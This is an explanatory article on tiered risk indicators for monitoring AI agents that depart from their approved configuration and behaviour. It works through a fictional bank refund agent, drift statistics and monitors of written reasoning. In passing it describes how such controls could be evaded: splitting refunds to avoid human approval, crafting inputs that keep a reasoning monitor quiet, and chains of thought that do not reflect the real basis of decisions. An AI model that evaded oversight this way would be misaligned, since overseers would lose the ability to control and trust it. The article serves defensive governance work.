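# Key risk indicator tiers for AI agents that depart from their approved state

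## What are key risk indicator tiers, and what is an AI agent's approved state?

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurement that an organisation tracks because a change in it signals that a risk is rising. Banks use KRIs to monitor operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. They commonly sort the readings into green, amber and red bands, meaning continue, review and act immediately. Key risk indicator tiers for AI agents use the same bands. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. An agent at a bank might search a database, conclude that the bank owes a customer money, and send the payment. An organisation that deploys an agent authorises a particular model, set of instructions, tools, permissions and range of behaviour, and the record of what it authorised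 is the agent's approved state. A deviation tier grades how far the running agent has moved from that state, and each tier has a set response, which is to continue (green), review (amber) or contain (red).

Nobody appears to have published a standard under this name. The scheme is a proposal that combines several practices. The tiers come from operational risk management. The practice of recording an approved system and re-checking it comes from model risk management, which banks use to list, validate and monitor their quantitative models. The ideas for applying both to agents come mostly from papers published in 2025 and 2026. These ideas have little operating record, and the combined scheme has none yet.

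### What counts as a risk indicator

Almost any number could serve as an indicator, so the definition needs to be strict. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guidance paper from a professional body for risk managers, requires an explicit link between the number and a specific risk. Customer complaints qualify because when they rise, it is more likely that some process is going wrong. An indicator is "key" when it tracks an especially important risk, or tracks a risk especially well.

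The example of a fictional bank's refund agent will help distinguish related terms. The agent is allowed to look up orders, email customers and issue refunds of up to $200. Larger refunds need a human's approval. In its approved pattern of work, 70% of tool calls are lookups, 20% are refunds and 10% are emails.

The number of customer requests the agent closes each day is a performance indicator, because it measures how well the work is going. The share of its tool calls that are refunds is a risk indicator if a jump in that share makes wrongful payouts more likely. The $200 rule is a control, because it stops something from happening. A $180 refund that goes to a fraudster is an incident.

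Performance indicators usually measure what has already happened, while risk indicators give signs of what may happen next. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) uses the example of customers who buy on credit. Write-offs of unpaid accounts are a performance indicator, since the customer has already failed to pay. The latest financial results of the company's 25 largest customers are a risk indicator, since they may show who will fail to pay next.

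In practice, the same measure can be a risk, control or performance indicator, depending on who uses it. The Institute of Operational Risk describes a trading firm that counts transactions the other party has not yet confirmed. For the team that chases confirmations, the count shows how well a control is working. For the dealers, it measures performance, because it reflects their errors. For the team that settles the trades, it is a risk indicator, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail at settlement. Similarly, a customer service manager may welcome a rise in the refund share that worries a fraud officer, so whoever lists an agent's indicators has to write down which risk each one is for.

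The distinction between an indicator and a control matters more for an agent than for a trading desk. Beasley and colleagues warn that a KRI "does not manage or treat risk" and that a badly designed one can create a false sense of security. They also say that KRIs can serve as controls by setting limits on certain actions. These statements are consistent if the KRI's value is only the trigger, and the control is the limit together with whatever enforces it. If a dashboard turns red while the refund agent keeps paying refunds, the KRI has measured the problem but no control has acted on it.

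For incidents, the same paper traces a loss back to an intermediate event and then to a root cause. It recommends indicators as near to the root cause as possible, because they leave more time to act. In its example, a company breaks the terms of its loans after falling sales and a shortage of cash, which follow troubles in the industry, in pricing or in the workforce. A comparable chain for the refund agent would start with a change to the underlying model, lead to a rising share of refunds, and end in lost money. The refund share is therefore an intermediate indicator, and by the time it moves, some bad refunds have probably gone out. The Institute's guidance notes that truly leading indicators are rare, and that collecting and checking the data takes time, so even a good indicator describes the recent past.

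### Appetite, tolerance and thresholds

How far the refund share may rise before anyone acts depends on how much risk the bank will accept. Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Tolerance is a narrower term for the variation it will accept around one target, though many firms use the two terms interchangeably. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which the tier changes and a person or system has to respond.

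For the refund agent, the appetite might be a sentence in a board paper saying that the bank accepts small losses from wrongful refunds in exchange for fast service. The tolerance might cap those losses as a share of what the agent pays out in a month. The threshold would then be a value of the refund share, which doesn't measure losses. Much of the difficulty in setting thresholds is judging how the refund share relates to those losses.

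The practitioner article *Six steps for preventive KRIs* describes thresholds as one way to express risk appetite, with lower thresholds usually meaning less appetite. O'Reilly's *Thresholds and Risk Appetite*, an extract from a risk management textbook, also starts from the business's willingness to take a risk, and calls it poor practice to start from whatever data is available.

Thresholds often come in a series, each alerting someone more senior. In an example from the Institute of Operational Risk, a firm normally has between 50 and 100 open complaints a month. Local managers must act at 100, their division is also told at 120, and general management is told at 150. A threshold can be a cap, a floor, or a "collar" that sets both. Agents often need a collar. For example, if the refund agent's lookups fell from 70% of its calls to 40%, it might be paying customers without checking their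 orders, and a cap on refunds alone could catch that late. The bands above and below the target can have different widths. In the textbook's example, the target is 5 and the green band runs from 4 to 6, but amber covers 2 and 3 on the low side and only 7 on the high side.

### Where the green, amber and red bands came from

Bank supervisors gave firms a reason to monitor operational risk, but practitioners seem to have developed the coloured bands. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced its operational risk principles in 2003, revised them in 2011 to include lessons from the financial crisis, and revised them again in 2021, according to its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021).

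In 2010, most industries still had no explicit duty to use risk indicators, according to guidance from the Institute of Operational Risk. Banks were under indirect pressure to use them, because those with the more advanced methods of calculating capital for operational risk had to include "business environment and internal control factors" in the calculation. The Institute considered indicators the best way to supply these factors. When it published the guidance, it said that regulators, academics and other professional bodies had largely overlooked the design of KRIs.

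In the 2010 guidance, a green value is within normal parameters and needs no action. An amber value is higher or lower than normal, and managers must decide whether to act in the near future. A red value is far too high or too low, and managers must act at once. Where a firm has zero tolerance, the guidance suggests dropping amber. This clearly suits the refund agent's refunds above $200 that no human approved, which should go straight to red.

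A month later, in December 2010, Beasley and colleagues published a paper for COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting, auditing and finance associations. They already called green, yellow and red "common choices", but neither document says who used the colours first. The COSO paper uses them to show whether the firm is on course to meet its plan, which is slightly different from the Institute's table, where they show how much risk the firm is exposed to.

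Both papers assume that a manager reads the colours in a report. The Institute's guidance discusses reporting intervals from daily to yearly, but an agent could issue a great many refunds between two monthly reports. This is the main reason why red has to mean containment in the proposed scheme, rather than a call for a manager to act, as in the older practice. Containment is any measure that limits what the agent can do, from removing one tool to full suspension.

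### What the approved state contains

Bands need a reference point to measure from, and in ordinary model risk management that point is simple, because a credit scorecard keeps the same inputs, calculations and outputs until somebody changes it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue in *Recursive Governance* that this assumption fails for agents, because an agent selects which tools to call, and in what order, only while it is running. They propose describing each agent in a version-controlled file that records the model, its provider and exact version, the tools, the other agents it depends on, and a hash of the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash.

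*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a preprint about governance software from the author's own company, uses a similar definition that covers the system prompt, model, tool set and configuration. Both lists mostly contain things a program can read from a file. An approval covers more than that. The full record for the refund agent might look like this.

| Part of the approved state | What the record holds | For the refund agent |
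| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Provider, model name, exact version | One dated version of a provider's model |
| System prompt | Full text and its hash | The bank's refund policy, written as instructions |
| Tools | Every tool, and whether it only reads or also acts | Order lookup (reads); email and refund (act) |
| Permissions | Limits on each tool and on the records it can reach | Refunds up to $200 |
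| Memory and data sources | What the agent may retain, and what it reads | Order records, policy documents, any notes on earlier cases |
| Human approval rules | Which actions wait for a person | Refunds above $200 |
| Expected behaviour | A sample or summary of normal work | 70% lookups, 20% refunds, 10% emails |

The record should describe the approval rules in more detail than a yes or no. Narayanan and Nagaraj distinguish five levels of oversight. At the first, a human approves every action. At the second, actions go ahead after a delay unless a human steps in, and at the third, a human reviews the logs daily. At the fourth, the agent refers only exceptions to a human, and at the fifth, nobody reviews individual actions. The refund agent's large refunds are at the first level, while its small ones may be at the fourth. Giving the whole agent one number would hide this difference, which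 matters to an approver.

The last row of the table differs in kind from the others. A program can compare a prompt or a list of permissions with the record and get a plain match or mismatch. Behaviour varies even when nothing has changed, because the model picks its steps partly at random and customers ask for different things. Suppose the refund agent's true refund share is exactly 20%. In a sample of 1,000 tool calls, chance alone would put the observed share anywhere between about 17.5% and 22.5% nineteen times out of twenty. (That treats the calls as independent. Real ones are not, since a refund usually follows a lookup, so the true range could be wider or narrower.)

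Expected behaviour therefore has to be a range around a baseline, which is the reference record or sample the organisation uses to measure deviation. The baseline is reliable only if it comes from a representative period. If the bank approved its agent on a quiet month's traffic, the busy season will look like a deviation.

### How an agent leaves its approved state when nobody has changed it

The clearest way for an agent to depart from its approved state is through a change made by the model's provider. Most organisations don't run the underlying model themselves but send requests to a company that does. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that the provider controls the model and its safety tuning and can change them on its own schedule. An agent that passed every test yesterday may be running on a different model today, with no entry in the bank's change log. The bank can reduce this exposure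 by staying on a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, though providers eventually retire old versions.

The two authors also propose having software regularly query the provider for version changes. That helps only when the provider announces the change. If something changes under the same version name, every configuration check will still pass, and the difference can show up only in the agent's behaviour. The authors have tested their framework only in a simulation with 17 invented agents, so their argument shows that this can happen, but not how often.

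An agent can also depart from its approved state without any change by the provider. The documents, outside data feeds and outputs of other agents that it reads can all change. If it keeps notes on past cases, these accumulate and influence later decisions. Its users' behaviour can change too. Suppose a faulty product causes a sharp rise in the bank's refund requests, and the agent's mix of calls moves from 70/20/10 to 60/30/10. The agent may be following every instruction correctly, yet the indicator moves just as it would if the model had gone wrong. The cause can't be identified from the deviation alone, which is a good reason to have an amber tier in which a person investigates.

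These quiet routes differ from a change that somebody inside the organisation makes without permission. Quadri uses "definition drift" for an edit after approval that skips a new review, such as a swapped model, an extra tool that can write data, or a weakened prompt, and "capability drift" for calls, during operation, to tools outside the approved set. Drift more often means deviation that builds up over time without a deliberate, approved change, so a single unauthorised edit is a deviation but not drift in that sense. The distinction matters because a comparison with the file catches the edit at once, while detecting slow movement may require weeks of data.

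### Deviation tiers and inherent risk classes

The word "tier" is used for two different ratings, which causes confusion. An inherent risk class rates how much harm an agent could do, given its impact, autonomy and tools, while a deviation tier rates how far the agent has moved from its approved state. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat the inherent class as a fixed property of the agent's design and keep it separate from the agent's current status. Their "Tier 1" is the most dangerous class. They argue that if a high inherent score were enough to trigger quarantine, the most important agents could never run.

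Two fictional agents illustrate the grid. One tells customers when branches are open and can only read a public timetable. The other sends wire transfers without asking anyone.

| | In its approved state | Far from its approved state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low inherent risk: opening-hours agent** | Green. It answers as expected. | Red. After a model update it makes ten times as many searches per question. |
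| **High inherent risk: wire-transfer agent** | Green. Its configuration and pattern of transfers match the record. | Red. It is calling a payment tool that nobody approved. |

People often get the top-right and bottom-left cells wrong. The opening-hours agent can do little harm, but it is no longer the agent that the bank approved, and pausing it causes little disruption. The wire-transfer agent could lose millions, but it is green because it still matches its approved state.

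In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, an agent's current status also did not always match its capacity for harm. After an agent that executes trades failed its test, the framework blocked a report-formatting agent with an inherent risk score of 4.8 out of a possible 38, while a credit-decision agent with a score of 33.8 stayed in service. The formatting agent had not itself deviated, but it depended, through a chain of other agents, on the one that failed.

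Green also means less for agent deviation than it does in banking. In the Institute of Operational Risk's table, green suggests that the organisation faces no significant risk and that its controls are adequate. A green deviation tier means only that the agent still matches its approved state. An agent that a bank wrongly approved to send wire transfers unsupervised will stay green while it sends them.

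## How can departure from the approved state be measured?

No single measurement covers the whole approved state. A program can check exactly whether an agent's configuration file matches the approved copy, but this covers only the file's contents. Approval logs show whether people oversee the agent as the record requires. Counts of tool calls and the text of the agent's reasoning show how it behaves. It is hardest to measure whether the agent still uses a term such as "eligible for a refund" in the same sense as the organisation. The evidence for these measurements gets weaker in roughly this order. The configuration check relies on ordinary cryptography, while the paper proposing the measure of meaning reports no trial on a working agent.

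### Comparing the configuration with the approved copy

Quadri's KYA software reduces the approved configuration to one hash and later checks whether the current configuration still produces it. It selects the fields that affect what the agent may do and ignores those that change in normal use, such as counters and timestamps. It then writes the selected fields in a fixed format, so that differences in layout don't change the hash, and hashes the result. If the new hash differs from the approved one, the software looks up the approved version and lists the fields that differ, such as the system prompt, the model or a particular tool. It adds this list to a tamper-evident log and alerts a human reviewer.

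Quadri counts 18 of these "policy-bearing" fields, although the published list has 19 names. They include the system prompt, the model, the permitted and forbidden tools, the human approval mode, the power to override or reverse decisions, the other agents it may delegate to, and the classes of data it handles. Publishing the list is useful because an auditor can see what the check leaves out, such as a spending limit. If the fictional bank keeps its refund agent's $200 limit in the payment system, and not in the prompt or the tool's definition, somebody could raise it to $2,000 without changing the hash.

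The result also shows only whether a field has changed. Correcting a typo in the refund agent's prompt and deleting the instruction to check orders would both produce a new hash, and both would appear in the list as a change to the system prompt. Somebody has to read the old and new prompts to judge how serious the change is. A configuration mismatch is therefore hard to place on a scale from green to red without a further rule about which fields matter most.

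Comparing hashes also fails to detect a change by someone who can edit both the prompt and the stored hash, so KYA lets the organisation sign the approved hash with a cryptographic key. KYA also keeps every old version, and restoring one adds a new entry without erasing any others. Each version records when the change reportedly happened and when the database stored it. A large gap between the two times may indicate backdating, but a slow system or a wrong clock could also cause it.

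Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest comparing the prompt's hash at every run for agents in the highest inherent risk class, daily for the middle class and weekly for the lowest. A weekly comparison could leave an edited prompt in service for almost seven days, and it would miss an edit that somebody reversed between checks.

Quadri acknowledges that the detector doesn't catch changes in the behaviour of the provider's model, the data a tool returns or the documents the agent searches. A matching hash is therefore good evidence against an unauthorised edit, but little evidence of anything else. Better logs would help detect some of these other changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj want every run to record the agent's input (as a hash), reasoning, tool calls and output, and the data each tool returned. With that record, the bank could at least find out later that its order database had begun to mark delivered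 parcels as lost.

### Checking oversight as people practise it

The configuration file sets out how much human approval an agent should have, but the agent may run with less. KYA logs the approval mode in the file and the mode in force at each run, then compares the two over many runs. Quadri gives the example of an agent set to "hybrid" mode that runs on its own 90% of the time, even though its hash would match throughout. Quadri treats such a gap as a regulatory problem under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight.

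However, 90% may be correct. If nine in ten of the refund agent's payments are for less than $200, it should make those payments without asking anyone. The bank would learn more from a narrower measure, such as the share of refunds above $200 that had a recorded approval before payment. The approved value is 100%, so a single missing approval counts as a deviation.

This measure can still miss some departures. A reviewer who approves 300 refunds an hour leaves the same record as one who reads each case, unless the log also shows how long each decision took. The agent could also avoid the approval needed for a $360 refund by paying the customer two refunds of $180. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give a similar example in which one transfer of $4,800 looks normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest someone is splitting a larger sum to avoid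 a reporting rule. They propose a separate check for such patterns in the sequence of actions, since no single action reveals them.

### Measuring the mix of tool calls

The simplest measurement of behaviour compares how often the agent uses each tool now with how often it did so in the baseline. Credit-risk teams already have a statistic for this kind of comparison, the Population Stability Index (PSI). They use it to check whether recent loan applicants resemble the ones on whom the bank built its scoring model. It adds up one term for each category:

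PSI = sum of (recent share − baseline share) × ln(recent share ÷ baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero if the share hasn't changed and positive if it has moved in either direction, so rises and falls can't cancel out. Suppose the refund agent's mix moves from 70% lookups, 20% refunds and 10% emails to 60%, 32% and 8%.

| Tool | Baseline share | Recent share | Difference | ln(recent ÷ baseline) | Contribution to PSI |
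| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.0154 |
| Refund | 0.20 | 0.32 | +0.12 | +0.470 | 0.0564 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.223 | 0.0045 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | | **0.0763** |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 means a shift worth investigating, and anything higher means a major change. By this rule the refund agent is still green, although the share of its calls that are refunds has risen by 60%. At 1,000 calls a day, that means 320 refunds instead of 200. If emails stayed at 8%, the refund share would have to reach about 34% before the PSI crossed 0.1, and about 43% before it crossed 0.25.

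The two levels are rules of thumb from credit scoring, and they seem to have become standard through use rather than statistical derivation. Narayanan and Nagaraj name PSI as a standard drift test but give no alert level for it. A level of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of false alarms, because it ignores the number of observations. For an unchanged agent with three tools, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 2 divided by the number of recent calls, assuming independent calls and a large baseline. On 1,000 calls the average is 0.002, so a value of 0.076 is far too high to be due to chance. On 20 calls the average is about 0.1, so an unchanged agent would score around the alert level. This is a serious problem for an agent that a program checks every few minutes, though it may matter little for a scorecard with thousands of applicants.

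PSI also treats all tools alike. If the agent doubled its emails to 20% of calls, cut its lookups to 60% and left refunds at 20%, the PSI would be 0.085. That is higher than the score for the surge in refunds, although extra emails presumably cost much less than extra refunds. The obvious remedy is to track the refund share as a separate indicator. Over 1,000 calls, a share of 32% would be far above what chance would produce. PSI remains useful for catching changes that nobody thought to track separately.

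The PSI formula divides by zero if the agent starts using a tool it never used in the baseline. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. For example, if the agent starts making 1% of its calls to a fourth tool, that tool adds 0.046 to the PSI with a replacement value of 0.01%, but only 0.021 with 0.1%. Comparing each call with the list of approved tools is simpler and safer here, since any call outside the list is a deviation.

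The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is closely related to PSI and measures how badly the baseline shares would predict the recent ones. It multiplies each recent share by ln(recent share ÷ baseline share) and sums the results. For the refund agent's new mix, it is 0.040. Swapping the baseline and recent data gives 0.036, and PSI is the sum of the two figures, so an alert level set for PSI can't be used for KL divergence without adjustment.

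Marín and Chaudhary use KL divergence to track, separately, an agent's recent tool calls and the outcomes of its recent transactions. Tracking outcomes might show that the bank is reversing more of the refund agent's payments even though the mix of tool calls is steady. They have built software that does this but leave its empirical evaluation to later work.

Totals also omit the order and content of the calls. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes three measurements of tool use that together cover more. A chi-squared test compares how often the agent uses each tool across windows of time and, unlike PSI, takes the number of calls into account. An edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of calls into another. If the refund agent began to pay before looking up the customer's order, the mix of tools would stay the same, but the edit distance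 would detect the reversal. KL divergence compares the distributions of values that the agent passes to each tool, and is the only one of the three that would detect a rise in the typical refund from $40 to $180.

### A simulation of how quickly agents drift

Rath combines these three measurements with nine others in an Agent Stability Index, which runs from 0 to 1 (perfectly stable). The other nine cover how consistent the agents' answers and reasoning are, how well several agents work together, and warning signs such as new kinds of error or more frequent human correction. Rath then tracks the index across 847 workflows in report automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring.

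Rath simulated all 847 workflows, modelling systems with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two older Claude models and setting the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The results therefore describe a model of how agents might drift rather than observations of agents in service. Each workflow's first 20 interactions served as its baseline.

In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. The decline sped up from 0.08 points per 50 interactions in the first 100 interactions to 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. By 500 interactions, drift had affected 53.2% of financial analysis systems and 31.8% of report automation systems, a difference Rath attributes to the greater room for interpretation in financial work. Drifted systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable systems, and needed human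 intervention about three times as often. Rath also simulated remedies, and found that including examples from the baseline period in the prompt slowed the decline. Over 200 interactions, the index fell from 0.93 to 0.86 with the examples and from 0.94 to 0.67 with no remedy.

These figures have problems even as simulation results. Rath's formal rule detects drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but the median onset of 73 interactions uses a threshold of 0.85, and the comparison of task success uses 0.70. The formal rule would have given a later onset. The comparison is also partly circular because human intervention is one of the index's twelve components, so systems with low index values will by definition tend to need more intervention.

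The baseline of 20 interactions is also very short. If the refund agent's true refund share were 20%, its first 20 calls could easily include anywhere from one to eight refunds by chance. A bank that used those calls as its baseline might record an approved share of 5% or 40%, and that error would affect every later comparison.

Marín and Chaudhary cite Rath's figures to support their claim that an agent without adaptive controls crosses a safety limit within hundreds of operations of its first breakdown. They also cite eleven failures that a different team documented with live agents. The passage citing Rath is headed "Anchoring to observed data", but Rath's workflows were simulated, as Marín and Chaudhary mention, so the figures can't anchor the claim to observed data. Rath's paper is more useful as a list of things to measure than as an estimate of how soon a real agent will drift.

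### Comparing the agent's reasoning with approved reasoning

An agent's reasoning might change while its mix of calls and its results stay the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for new reasons that somebody could learn to exploit. To detect this, they monitor the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

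They start with an embedding model, a separate program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow pointing in some direction. The average of the arrows from approved runs is a centroid, which they call the Golden Path. The average of the most recent runs (the latest 100 in their simulation) gives another centroid, and the drift metric depends on the angle between the two:

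D = 1 − cosine of the angle between the approved centroid and the recent centroid

D is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. An angle of 10 degrees gives a D of about 0.015, and 20 degrees gives about 0.06.

In an approved run, the refund agent might typically reason that the order exists, the parcel never arrived and the amount is within the limit. In a recent run, it might reason that the order exists, the customer sounds upset and a small refund would settle the matter. Both runs consist of a lookup and a $50 refund, so counting tool calls would not distinguish them, but comparing embeddings of the chains of thought probably would.

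Because D compares averages, it is much better at finding a general shift than a rare fault. If 90 of the last 100 chains of thought matched the Golden Path exactly and the other ten were unrelated to it (their arrows were at right angles to it), D would be at most about 0.006. Changes can also cancel out, for example if the agent became more lenient with some customers and stricter with others. The alarm threshold for D depends on a calibration that allows for both sample sizes.

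The metric also needs a sound baseline, since an average of poor reasoning would make later poor reasoning look normal. Narayanan and Nagaraj set four conditions before an organisation may register a Golden Path:

- The test prompts must cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual cases and hostile inputs.
- The chains of thought must not vary too much among themselves, with a ceiling that depends on the agent's inherent risk class.
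- There must be at least 500 of them for the highest inherent risk class, 200 for the middle one and 50 for the lowest.
- People must read at least 10% of them and mark them as acceptable reasoning.

The last condition leaves a fair amount of room for error. If 10 of 500 chains of thought were unacceptable and reviewers read 50 at random, they would have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. For the refund agent, it would make sense to read every case close to the $200 limit and sample the rest.

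A new model version invalidates the baseline, because a different model may phrase the same reasoning differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj would discard the Golden Path and build a new one after a change to either the model or the embedding model. If the provider changed the model without notice, a jump in D might be the bank's first warning, but it wouldn't show whether the agent's decisions had become worse or only its wording had changed.

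A more basic worry is that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Narayanan and Nagaraj raise this objection themselves, citing experiments published in 2023 by Turpin et al. and Lanham et al. These found that features of the input can shape a model's explanation without being mentioned in it, and that the faithfulness of explanations varies with model size and task. For example, the refund agent might be more generous to customers who write in a certain style, while its chain of thought always cites the returns policy.

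Narayanan and Nagaraj reply that D is a proxy and doesn't guarantee that the agent's hidden reasoning is correct or unchanged. They claim that a large and lasting shift in stated reasoning is unlikely while an agent is working normally, so such a shift deserves a review. They want the metric to run alongside tests of the agent's outputs, not replace them.

This is a good defence of moving an agent to amber when D is high, but a bank shouldn't rely on a low D to keep an agent green. The paper calls the metric a "necessary-but-not-sufficient" signal, but "necessary" seems too strong, since the real basis for the agent's decisions could change while its written reasoning stayed the same.

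Someone who knows the Golden Path could craft inputs that keep D low while steering the agent into harmful actions, which Narayanan and Nagaraj list as an open problem. They have also tested the metric only on artificial vectors, so their work doesn't show how much D varies when a real agent is behaving well.

### Comparing the agent's definitions with the authorised ones

An agent can follow its written instructions and still use a word in a sense that nobody approved. Doyle-Spare (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance in the Reasoning Layer*, describes a corporate lending agent that draws on three systems that each define "approved" differently. In the credit risk system, it means that the loan is within the bank's risk appetite; in the system that monitors loan conditions, that the borrower hasn't breached any; and in the collateral system, that the loan is adequately secured. The agent has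 to combine these into one working definition. If it gives the most weight to collateral, it may approve loans that the bank's policy would rule out, while all three systems record a valid outcome.

Her Semantic Deviation Index is meant to catch this before the agent acts. The bank first records its authorised definition, which must be traceable to a policy, under version control and available to software while the agent runs. A program then extracts the definition the agent is about to use and scores how far it is from the authorised one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above the bank's limit, a pre-execution gate holds the action until someone has settled the difference.

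For the refund agent, the term to check might be "eligible for a refund". Suppose the policy requires either a returned item or the courier's confirmation that the parcel is lost. After accumulating notes on many earlier cases, the agent might start to accept the customer's word instead. Its configuration would still match the approved one, and its refund share might rise too slowly for anyone to notice. A working index would compare the agent's definition with the policy's, so it could in principle flag the first refund paid on this basis.

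But it's not yet clear how to compute the score. Doyle-Spare doesn't specify the distance function, which could use embeddings, other measures of semantic similarity, or a formal map of concepts. Two banks could give the same pair of definitions different scores, so a value of 0.3 has no fixed meaning. Embeddings are particularly risky because a model may place two rules close together when they share most of their words, even if the rules conflict. For example, "refund only if the item has been returned" and "refund even if the item has not been returned" lead to opposite decisions when the item hasn't been returned.

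Extracting the agent's definition looks even harder, because a language model doesn't store its working meaning of "eligible" in a field that a program can read. If the program asks the agent for its definition, or takes it from the chain of thought, the objection about unfaithful reasoning applies again, since the stated definition may not be the one that drives the decision. The bank could instead run the agent on prepared cases, some with a returned item and some without, and see which ones it refunds. That would be more reliable, but it would test behaviour periodically rather than check every action in advance.

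Doyle-Spare wrote the paper as an independent practitioner, in response to a Basel Committee consultation. The paper is on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, but it does not represent a BIS position. She reports no empirical validation in deployed systems, and says that the methods for building the authorised definitions and setting the limits still need work. She advises starting with one term in one workflow. The refund bank could start by writing down exactly what "eligible for a refund" means, which would be worth doing even if the index never works.

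## How do several measurements become one tier?

An organisation with several measurements of an agent needs a rule for turning them into one tier. Suppose the fictional bank scores its refund agent on four parts of the approved state, from 0 (no deviation) to 100 (the scale's maximum). Amber starts at 40 and red at 70. The configuration file matches the approved copy, so configuration scores 0. The mix of tool calls has shifted slightly, so behaviour scores 20. Reviewers approved a few large refunds suspiciously fast, so oversight scores 10. But somebody has given the agent's account unapproved access to a second payment tool without changing the configuration file, so permissions scores 100.

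| Rule | Calculation | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-weight average | (0 + 20 + 100 + 10) ÷ 4 = 32.5 | Green |
| Worst single indicator | Highest of the four = 100 | Red |
| Average with overrides | 32.5, but an unapproved payment tool always means red | Red |

### Averages, worst cases and overrides

The average comes out green because three good scores dilute one very bad one. The bank could give permissions more weight, but because the other three scores average 10, permissions would need a third of the total weight to bring the agent to amber and two-thirds to bring it to red. At two-thirds, the other indicators would have a ninth each, so a completely rewritten prompt would add only 11 points. Dilution also gets worse as the bank adds indicators. If one of ten indicators scores 100 and the rest score 0, the average is 10.

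An average also needs scores that mean the same thing on every indicator, which is hard to arrange when a hash either matches or doesn't and a drift statistic changes gradually. The worst-indicator rule avoids this problem because each indicator can have its own thresholds, and the agent gets the most serious tier that any indicator reaches.

An average can never be higher than the highest score in it, so with the same thresholds it will never flag a deviation that the worst-indicator rule misses. It is useful only if its thresholds are lower. If all four scores were 38, each would be green, but the bank might reasonably worry about an agent that had moved that far in every respect. The bank could set the amber threshold at 35 for the average and keep it at 40 for single indicators.

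Overrides are conditions that set the tier regardless of the average. For the refund agent, they might be a call to an unapproved tool and a refund above $200 that no human approved. Hospital early-warning scores similarly add up points for several vital signs, but one extreme reading can also call for a response. The list of overrides has to stay short, because if every indicator has one, the bank is back to the worst-indicator rule, which has its own drawback.

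### False alarms when several indicators run at once

Suppose the bank watches ten independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm at any one check. A normal agent passes all ten with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the worst-indicator rule flags it at about 9.6% of checks. With twenty indicators, the figure is 18.2%. If the checks run every hour, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. If red means containment, the bank will repeatedly suspend a normal agent.

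Only indicators that fluctuate by chance cause these random false alarms. Hash comparisons and checks of each call against the list of approved tools don't fluctuate this way, although both can raise an alarm over an approved change that nobody recorded. If six of the ten indicators were exact checks like these, the other four would flag a normal agent 3.9% of the time. This is a good reason to give overrides to the exact checks and treat the statistical ones more cautiously.

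The usual remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate among the indicators, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Marín and Chaudhary's governance software, RiskGate, allows a combined rate of 1% for its two drift measures, so each gets 0.5%. With ten indicators, each would get 0.1%.

Lowering the false-alarm rate also makes the bank miss more real faults. Suppose a fault shifts a normally distributed indicator by three standard deviations. A single check would catch the fault about 75% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate, but only about 46% of the time with a 0.1% rate.

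RiskGate also compares how often it blocks requests from different groups of customers. Five such comparisons, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm about 23% of the time, so Marín and Chaudhary cut each rate to 1%. However, they apply the correction separately to each kind of detector and don't claim a combined rate for all of them. Anyone who installs RiskGate would still have to measure how often the whole system flags a normal agent.

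These figures assume that the indicators are independent, which they often aren't. The Population Stability Index, the refund share and the edit distance all come from the same log of tool calls, so an unusual day tends to move them together. If each indicator keeps its 1% rate, positive correlation makes the false alarms overlap, and the combined rate falls. Ten indicators that always moved together would flag a normal agent only 1% of the time, and five identical pairs would flag it 4.9% of the time. The combined rate can be at most 10%, and only if no two false alarms ever coincide. Marín and Chaudhary mistakenly write that positive dependence can push the combined rate above the independent figure. Their thresholds are still valid, because dividing the budget works whatever the correlation.

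Correlation between indicators can cause more false alarms when a bank requires more than one indicator to agree. Suppose the bank acts only when at least two of the ten indicators raise an alarm. If the indicators are independent, a normal agent will meet this condition about 0.4% of the time. If they are five identical pairs, the rate rises to 4.9%, because both indicators in a pair always raise a false alarm together. An average has a related problem, since three measurements of the same change in tool use count three times. Before the bank decides how many alarms amount to strong evidence, it should check past data to see which indicators tend to move together.

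### Rating inherent risk

The rules so far treat a refund agent and a wire-transfer agent alike. To take account of how much harm an agent could do, the bank needs an inherent risk rating. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate one as follows:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1, for an agent that only looks up information, to 10, for one that writes directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. Autonomy runs from 1 to 5, based on the five levels of oversight. The tool score adds 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones, capped at 20. The highest possible R is 38. An R of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the highest inherent risk class, and an R below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

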